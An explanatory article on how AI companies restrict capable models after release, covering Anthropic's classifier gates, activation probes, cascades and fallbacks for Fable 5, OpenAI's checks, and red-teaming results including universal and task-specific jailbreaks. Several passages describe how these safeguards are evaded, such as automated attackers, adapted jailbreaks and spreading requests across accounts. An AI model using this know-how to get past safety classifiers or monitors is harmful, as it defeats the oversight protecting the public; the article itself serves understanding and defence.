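# Can a capable AI model stay restricted after release? How long deployment-time limits last

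## What does it mean to restrict a model at deployment?

A deployment-time limit is a restriction that an AI company applies to a model while people are using it. The model itself stays the same, but software around it determines which requests get an answer, from which model, and for which customers. Companies use these limits to keep certain skills, such as breaking into computer systems, from most of the public while still selling everything else the model can do.

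The American company Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one large language model (a system that produces text and computer code in reply to written requests) as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure. Anthropic charged the same price for both. In a footnote to the launch announcement, it explained that the safeguards distinguish the two products and are the reason for their different names. The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a third pair in November, again based on one model.

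### Ability and access

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They determine how it turns a request into an answer, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. A model's capability is what it can do with those weights when nothing restricts it. Fable and Mythos have the same capability in this sense, but differ in how much of it customers can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models, Fable scores about as well as Mythos when its safeguards do not trigger. When they do, it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model.

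To remove an ability, a developer would have to change the model's weights, for instance by keeping certain material out of the training data or by training the model further so that it loses what it learned. Blocking access to the ability is quicker and easier to reverse. The developer can allow access for one customer and block it for another, and can change what is blocked within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable's safeguards the day after the launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

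The drawback is that the model keeps the blocked ability. Understanding AI pointed out that Fable can hack as well as Mythos without its safeguards, and someone who stole the weights would not face those safeguards. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-funded state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by theft. It did not think such attackers were prioritizing this.

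### Four forms of limit

The bluntest form is refusal by a classifier gate. The gate uses one or more classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into categories, to scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Fable 5's new gates cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). By default, when a gate blocks a request from software that programmers have connected to Fable, the request stops there and the programmers get a refusal that names the category that triggered it.

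Anthropic's own apps use fallback, which sends a flagged request to a weaker model and notifies the user. In June the weaker model was always Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 but biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fallback protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

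A silent downgrade also gives the user a worse answer, but without telling them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a silent downgrade for requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. It wrote that the change in quality "will not be visible to the user". After a day and a half of angry criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic replaced the silent downgrade with an ordinary fallback to Opus 4.8.

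Limits can also depend on the account. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, security professionals prove who they are and what they do, and the company loosens its limits accordingly. The lowest of three tiers, open to individuals with a government photo ID, covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier allows authorised break-in tests, accepts only organisations, and caps each at 75 users. The highest tier, with a cap of 25, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Similar arrangements, often called trusted access, exist elsewhere. Axios reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

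### Jailbreaks, false positives and uplift

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and sets a gate to block dessert recipes. A jailbreak is a way of using the assistant that gets a dessert recipe out of it despite the gate. The jailbreak is task-specific if it yields one recipe, such as apple cake, and the user has to rework it for the next dessert. It is universal if it works for all desserts, so that the user can work with the model, in Anthropic's definition, "as if its safeguards were not present". Red-teaming is attacking the system with permission. In this example, the company pays a few cooks to try to get dessert recipes out of the assistant, then fixes the weaknesses they find.

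Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than task-specific ones because serious misuse seldom takes just one answer. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic expected attackers to need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker with a task-specific jailbreak has to find a new one for each step.

A false positive is a harmless request that the gate stops, such as a question about the sugar in a tomato sauce, or the real one about protein. Some false positives are accidental, but others are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company sets its classifiers to block, and reports that this band is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only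 slightly past the gate reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway, not the dangerous ones.

Gates make these mistakes partly because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Scanning a program for security holes can help its owner fix them or an intruder break in. In a later post on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic put authorised break-in tests in a "high-risk dual use" category, where the difference between honest work and crime is who does it and with whose permission. The wording of a request often doesn't show this. Identity checks can supply some of the missing information, which is the main argument for tying limits to accounts.

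Uplift is the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. An apple cake recipe found in every cookbook provides no uplift, even if the user had to jailbreak the model to get it. A jailbreak can therefore work without mattering much, and disputes about whether a model "has been broken" are often about uplift.

The limits have changed as models became more capable. Developers first relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests, and they still do. Anthropic then added separate classifiers. It tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by challenging outsiders to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. For some time, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer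 certain that this was enough, and it set Fable's gate to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. Refusing all of these requests would have made the product useless to many students and researchers. Routing between models made the broad gate easier to tolerate because the people it stopped still got an answer from the second-best model. Each new method is added to the older ones, so a request to Fable may have to pass the gate and then the model's own training to refuse.

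### Three measures of durability

Whether a limit lasts depends on how much effort it takes to break it the first time, how quickly the developer finds and fixes the break, and how soon people can get the same capability elsewhere without the limit. Each of these can be measured separately.

Effort covers hours of skilled work, money, and the kind of access an attacker needs. An estimate of effort means little unless it specifies the kind of jailbreak. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models, which reach only into the safety margin, and some narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour. How long a minor jailbreak takes is poor evidence of how long a universal one would take. The first attacker may need months, but if that person publishes the method, others can obtain it with almost no effort. For this reason, Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks scores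 how easily others can obtain a technique separately from how much skill it takes to use.

The time to repair starts when an attacker first succeeds, which may be long before the developer finds out. To shorten this delay, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so it could look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The repair can be fairly quick because the developer doesn't have to change the model's weights. It trains a better classifier and swaps it in, as Anthropic did during the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. How much a fast repair helps depends on what the attacker wants. It would badly disrupt a weapons project that needs weeks of advice, but it does nothing about a thief who needed one working piece of attack code and already has it.

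The measure the developer controls least is how far the same capability has spread elsewhere. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw that month would have rated as serious if no other tool could have found it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output rates zero, even though the model and its gate have not changed. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable blocks. It tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and thinks letting it find and fix the rest is beneficial. Such a limit naturally ends when a competitor, or an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter, catches up.

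A limit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a limit would take a year to break but a freely available model with the same skill appears after three months, the limit delays access to that skill by only three months.

### What the developers are aiming for

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave more specific goals, which were to make every jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to add enough monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. These goals correspond to the first two measures, effort and repair. They do not address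 the third, because restrictions on Fable 5 cannot stop another company from training an equally good model.

The main doubt about this approach is that blocking access only delays misuse. The ability remains in the weights, attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, and rival models improve in the meantime. Anthropic concedes much of this in the same statement, where it said someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually and suspected that no company could currently offer perfect resistance.

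Delay can still help if defenders use the time. This is the argument for giving Mythos to Glasswing's members first. If they find and patch a flaw this month, an attacker who gets past Fable's gate next year can do little with it on machines whose owners have installed the patch. The argument is weaker for biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software update that they can send out overnight, so a delay of the same length probably provides less protection.

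## How do the gates and fallbacks work?

A gate gives defenders more time only if it recognises most of the dangerous requests. It also has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation and leave nearly all honest users unaffected. These aims conflict, and much of the engineering in current gates goes into reconciling them.

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write code that breaks into a company's server. While Fable processes the request, it is scored by a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it handles text). If the score is low, Fable answers as usual. If the score is high, the software passes the conversation to a separate language model that Anthropic trained to judge such exchanges, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The checks continue while Fable writes, so they can cut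 off an answer halfway. After a block in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees a notice.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the gate checks files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier chats, as well as what the user typed. A user can therefore trigger it by attaching a document they haven't read.

### From a written list to a classifier

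Each of these classifiers starts as a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists in plain language what to block and what to allow. (A different document, also called a constitution, describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.) A language model then writes many sample conversations that illustrate the rules, each labelled "block" or "allow". Developers call these samples synthetic data because no real user wrote them. For the cooking assistant that may not discuss desserts, a request for cheesecake might be labelled "block" and a question about the sugar in tomato sauce "allow". Anthropic trains a small language model on the samples until it can predict the right label for conversations it has not seen.

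To train the classifier for Fable's cybersecurity gate, Anthropic altered exchanges that broke its rules to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. Automated red-teamers then attacked the classifier over several rounds, and Anthropic added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps by itself, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

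The gate is fairly easy to revise because it starts from a written list. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August revision. The company rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use research questions. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

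Invented conversations differ from real ones, so a classifier can learn the samples well and still misjudge an unusual but honest question. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 Anthropic paper on the design behind these gates, lists training data closer to real traffic among the improvements still to be made.

Writing the list is difficult too, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

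| Category | Examples | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
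| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some of the boundaries are very fine. Taking malware apart to see how it works is considered benign while debugging it is prohibited, although both involve reading the same code and working out what it does. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited things, such as testing whether an attack can evade their own antivirus software, but prohibits them anyway because they are so common in real attacks. This gate doesn't cover other requests that might look related, such as those about online fraud or cheating in games, though separate classifiers block some of them.

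### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic's 2025 design used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer without access to the request. Testers found ways to get dangerous answers that looked harmless by themselves. The cooking assistant would have the same problem, because a classifier given only "bake for 40 minutes at 180 degrees" can't distinguish bread from cake.

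Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. It first judges the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks the answer so far alongside the request after each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words). This needed no special training, because the old request classifier worked well when it was also shown the answer.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model read the answers. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but that comparison rests on only 15 successful attacks, and the two systems protected different Claude models. Anthropic doesn't think the difference in models matters much, since it found in earlier work that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

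Even a gate that checks the whole conversation may not flag a harmful task right away. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could run for 300 turns, so the gate usually stopped the model fairly early, but an attacker could still keep whatever the model had produced by then.

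### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most people who use a chatbot are asking about recipes, emails or spreadsheets. A large classifier that checks every conversation therefore spends nearly all of its computing time on ones that don't need close checking. A classifier cascade avoids much of this waste by first checking every exchange with a classifier that uses little computing power, then sending only the suspicious ones to the large one.

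In the first cascade that Anthropic tested, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, running the second-stage classifier on everything would take 3 units per exchange. The cascade averages 1.3 units, with 1 for the first stage and 0.3 for the second, which checks only one exchange in ten. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute.

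The first stage can be fairly crude because the second stage can still let an exchange through, so a false alarm only uses some extra computing. Anthropic could therefore set the first stage to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is probably easier to build, but it also sends harmless requests, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage, which uses more computing.

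Anthropic's cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and had about the same rate of serious weaknesses. Much of the saving came from more efficient software, since the updated second stage alone would have cut compute by a factor of three.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the compute in the example, so further savings had to come mainly from there. Halving the second stage's compute would reduce the total from 1.3 to 1.15 units, while halving the first stage's would reduce it to 0.8. The obvious next step was to make the first stage use almost no compute.

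### How a probe reads activations

A probe is almost free because the expensive work is already done. The main model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. The probe multiplies them by a set of weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

- t is the position of the current token in the conversation, so t = 200 means the 200th token.
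- p(t) is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to that token.
- ψ(t) (psi) is the list of the model's activations at that token. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all of them into one long list.
- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. W · ψ(t) means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products.
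- b is a single number, also learned, that raises or lowers all the scores equally.
- σ (sigma) is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 50%, a z of 4 becomes about 98%, and a z of −4 becomes about 2%.

Anthropic estimated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters (weights) would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

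A probe that judged each token separately would be jumpy. One odd word could push the score over the threshold and end a harmless conversation. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the raw score, z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b, over the most recent tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Here z̄(t) is the averaged score at token t, and M is the number of tokens in the average. The window of M tokens slides forward as the conversation advances. Anthropic used M = 16, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows.

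With invented numbers, if 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next scores 8, the last token alone would make the exchange look more than 99.9% likely to be harmful. The average of the 16 scores is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the average would be 2, which corresponds to 88%. The averaged probe therefore responds to a steady run of moderately suspicious tokens but not to a single spike. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

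Training a probe is also difficult because each sample conversation has just one label, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chat about gardening before one turns to poisons, and only that one is labelled harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening, because half of the conversations that start this way are labelled harmful. The score there should be close to zero, because the opening is harmless in both.

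Anthropic solved this by making some tokens count more than others in training. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(z̄(t)/τ), where τ (tau) controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, the value Anthropic used, a token with an averaged score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the gardening chat a low score with almost no penalty, even in the conversation that later turns harmful, but a high score in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty. This matches how the gate works, since one alarm is enough to end an answer.

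Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. It also has to be trained separately for each model, because its weights only work on that model's activations.

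The final system uses the probe as its first stage and the Haiku-based classifier as its second. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic also reported that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

### How much cheaper, and how many fewer refusals?

The paper's two headline results are a 40-fold reduction in computing cost and a fall in the share of real traffic refused from 0.38% to 0.05%. They have different baselines. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the single exchange classifier, which was the most expensive of the four systems that Anthropic compared. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 paper on the older design. When Anthropic built its own updated version of that design for the comparison, it refused far less:

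| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about a third fewer requests than the rebuilt older design, but slightly more than the two systems before it. Small differences in the refusal rates probably mean little, since Anthropic measured them at different times. The final system used less compute than all three, about eight times less than the first cascade and almost 30 times less than the older design. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of trial runs on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

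All four systems dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's gates cover much more, so we can't use the 0.05% figure to estimate how often they stop users.

### Why most alarms are false

Most of the exchanges that a gate stops are harmless, even if the gate is very accurate, because harmful exchanges are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate checks 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If it stops 95% of the harmful exchanges and one in 2,000 of the harmless ones, it stops 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. About 98% of the exchanges it stops are therefore harmless.

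The company can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the gate blocks an exchange. Suppose it lowers the threshold so that the gate blocks 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. The gate now blocks four more harmful exchanges and about 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those four exchanges could lead to. Most people would probably say no if they would give someone a slightly better phishing email, but the answer may well be yes if one of them could supply a missing step towards a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives but thought that misuse could be catastrophic.

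The same choice creates the safety margin. The classifier scores requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. Because it makes mistakes near the point where requests become dangerous, the company sets the threshold below that point, and the margin is the gap between the two. For Fable 5, Anthropic made it wide enough that a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

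False positives mostly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable even rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." A lower average false-positive rate can hide this problem. A gate that flags 0.05% of all harmless traffic may flag almost nothing from accountants but a large share of virologists' requests.

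A company can narrow the margin safely only if its classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones. If it just raises the threshold, it lets through more of both. The August biology update combined a better classifier with a higher threshold. Anthropic also reported 60% fewer false positives from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

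### What happens after a flag at Anthropic

Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part, so Anthropic chooses that model by topic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that in most Claude apps, cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity, so it has its own cybersecurity gate. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer biology requests because it considers the model much less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that could lead to serious risk.

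Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, now has gates much like Fable's. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, riskier cybersecurity requests, such as break-in tests, go to Opus 4.8, while dual-use biology requests and a small set of frontier AI development tasks go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract Opus 5.5's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use for distillation, get no fallback. Opus 5.5 still scans source code for flaws and answers everyday health questions.

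In the apps, a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the gate again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may refuse as well.

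When the gate blocks a request, programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. Programmers can let Anthropic pick the fallback model for each category or choose up to three models from a permitted list. If the gate interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written. For about an hour afterwards, the system usually sends later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model to avoid another likely refusal.

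Anthropic also charges for some refusals, to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Customers pay for requests that the gate stops before the model has written anything if the category is biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction. Anthropic chose these three because they had few false positives as of September 2026. Cybersecurity refusals at that stage are free, which suggests that the cybersecurity gate still stops many legitimate requests. Attackers can therefore test that gate more cheaply.

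### What happens after a flag at OpenAI

OpenAI began with rerouting as well. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a programming model that was the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. This rerouting could apply to a whole account, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

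OpenAI introduced a delay with GPT-5.6 for requests about cybersecurity or biology that look risky. The user sees a message that additional safety checks are needed. If the answer passes, it continues. If it doesn't, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI may offer users who don't want to wait a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. Users always choose whether to switch, whereas Anthropic's apps switch by default.

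If someone sends many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to every request from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to security or biology. New risky activity extends the period. OpenAI notes that seeing one of these messages does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

OpenAI tightened these measures for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes training the model to refuse, checking its use with classifiers, and looking for abuse afterwards. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers have read activations, as Anthropic's probes do. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get refusals on a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and its monitoring draws on more of their activity.

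Astra also has a separate monitor for actions the model itself takes without its user's authorisation. It checks the model's reasoning and actions and can interrupt a task. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, users may be asked to review the action before the task continues. In software connected directly to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expects false alarms here too, including in long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

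Checking an account's history is a sensible response to the base-rate problem. One flag is weak evidence about a person when 98% of flags are false, but 20 flags in a week are much harder to attribute to chance. However, a gate's mistakes are not random. A security researcher who asks about malware every day will be flagged every day for the same innocent reason. Account history therefore separates attackers and researchers from ordinary users, but it can't reliably separate them from each other. Anthropic's use of "account trust signals" to reduce false positives has the same problem. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts so that none of them collects many flags.

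## How long do the gates hold against skilled attackers?

Companies usually measure the strength of a gate by paying people to attack it. Anthropic did this with its first classifiers, which it described in a 2025 paper. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company put a revised version online for a week and let anyone attack it. A few hundred people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

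The revised version refused far fewer harmless questions than the prototype, so it may have been easier to get past. But a larger group of attackers is also more likely to include someone who succeeds. "No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" is hard to interpret without knowing who the attackers were, what access they had and what counted as success.

### Twenty serious breaks in 1.5 million queries

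For its January 2026 paper, Anthropic had red-teamers attack the older pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier that replaced it, and the first cascade. Most worked through a bounty programme, which pays for successful attacks. They had to find one attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as the answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

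| Design | Queries from attackers | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |

The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that breaks occur independently and at a constant rate. Each interval covers the true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the exchange classifier's true rate were 32 breaks per million queries, attackers would find about seven breaks in 226,000 queries on average, and would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A rate much above 32 is therefore hard to reconcile with the two breaks they found. Similar reasoning rules out rates below about 1 per million.

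The exchange classifier looks twice as hard to break as the older design, but its interval contains almost all of the older design's interval. Two systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the counts directly. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries sent to these two systems and accounted for two of the 15 breaks. If both were equally weak, it would account for 3.7 breaks on average, and for two or fewer about one time in four by chance.

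The evidence of improvement is stronger when the cascade is included. The two newer designs together had 7 breaks in 795,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the older design, they would do this well by chance about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger than this figure suggests, because Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty rules for the cascade. Queries are also not independent, since one person may send thousands while refining a single idea. The newer designs are probably stronger, but the exact factor is unreliable.

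Attackers also reported how long they had worked. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The five serious breaks of the cascade took 33 hours on average. Anthropic emphasised that no single jailbreak in the cascade test got answers to every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. That is a harder target than half the detail, so the attackers' failure to reach it doesn't show that the cascade did better than the other two.

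Anthropic added in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that the programme had missed.

Red-teamers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, which used the probe. Again, no attack got all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This system also had the lowest rate of serious breaks of any design, and red-teamers took the longest to find its first break. Given what happened with the cascade, this is encouraging evidence that the system can resist bounty hunters, but it doesn't show how the system would do against the best experts.

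### Fable 5 before its launch

The weapons questions called for written answers, but in a cyberattack the model can do much of the work itself over many steps. Anthropic therefore needed new tests for Fable 5's cybersecurity gate. It wrote tasks such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware and taking over a target system. Models like Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed at one, it was probably because of the gate rather than a lack of skill. But an attacker who got Fable 5 to complete a task may have gained nothing that an older model couldn't provide.

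The largest test was a public bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, which worked on simpler tasks with legitimate uses and had to be tailored to the question. Participants could write the model's standing instructions and use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work. That model was Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, but Anthropic had given it the same classifier and its own version of the probe.

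A smaller, private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. This is much weaker evidence than the public result because it rests on far fewer attempts. At the public contest's rate of two task-specific jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average. Even a gate ten times easier to break would probably have blocked all 2,000 attempts.

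Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards. The attacker could run the target model for up to 400 turns and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57% with Opus 4.8, each behind its normal safeguards. With Fable 5, it completed 5%. This comparison is the clearest evidence that Fable 5's gate was much stronger than the earlier safeguards, because the attacker and benchmark were the same for all three models. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and dual use. A better attacker might have completed more tasks.

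Four other outside testers worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks, though it found that the gate blocked borderline requests inconsistently. A partner that Anthropic does not name attacked the final launch safeguards with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests.

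Trajectory Labs got further, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these didn't work on other tasks. It then spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published technique, which produced answers to some single questions and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

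### Hours for one answer, days for a long task

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

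The unnamed partner's 0% result and the institute's quick success involved the same safeguards and the same kind of request. The results most likely differ because the partner used known jailbreaks, while the institute developed its own. Anthropic can train a classifier on public attacks. A gate needs to do well against these, but that is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who adapts to it.

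The institute's earlier work suggests that safeguards have become harder to break. In a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The institute had still found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

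Fable 5 can't simply be added to this trend. The institute cautioned against comparing Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models based on the time and effort it spent on testing, because its results were interim and came from a compressed testing period. It also had to adapt its methods to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, which was another reason for caution.

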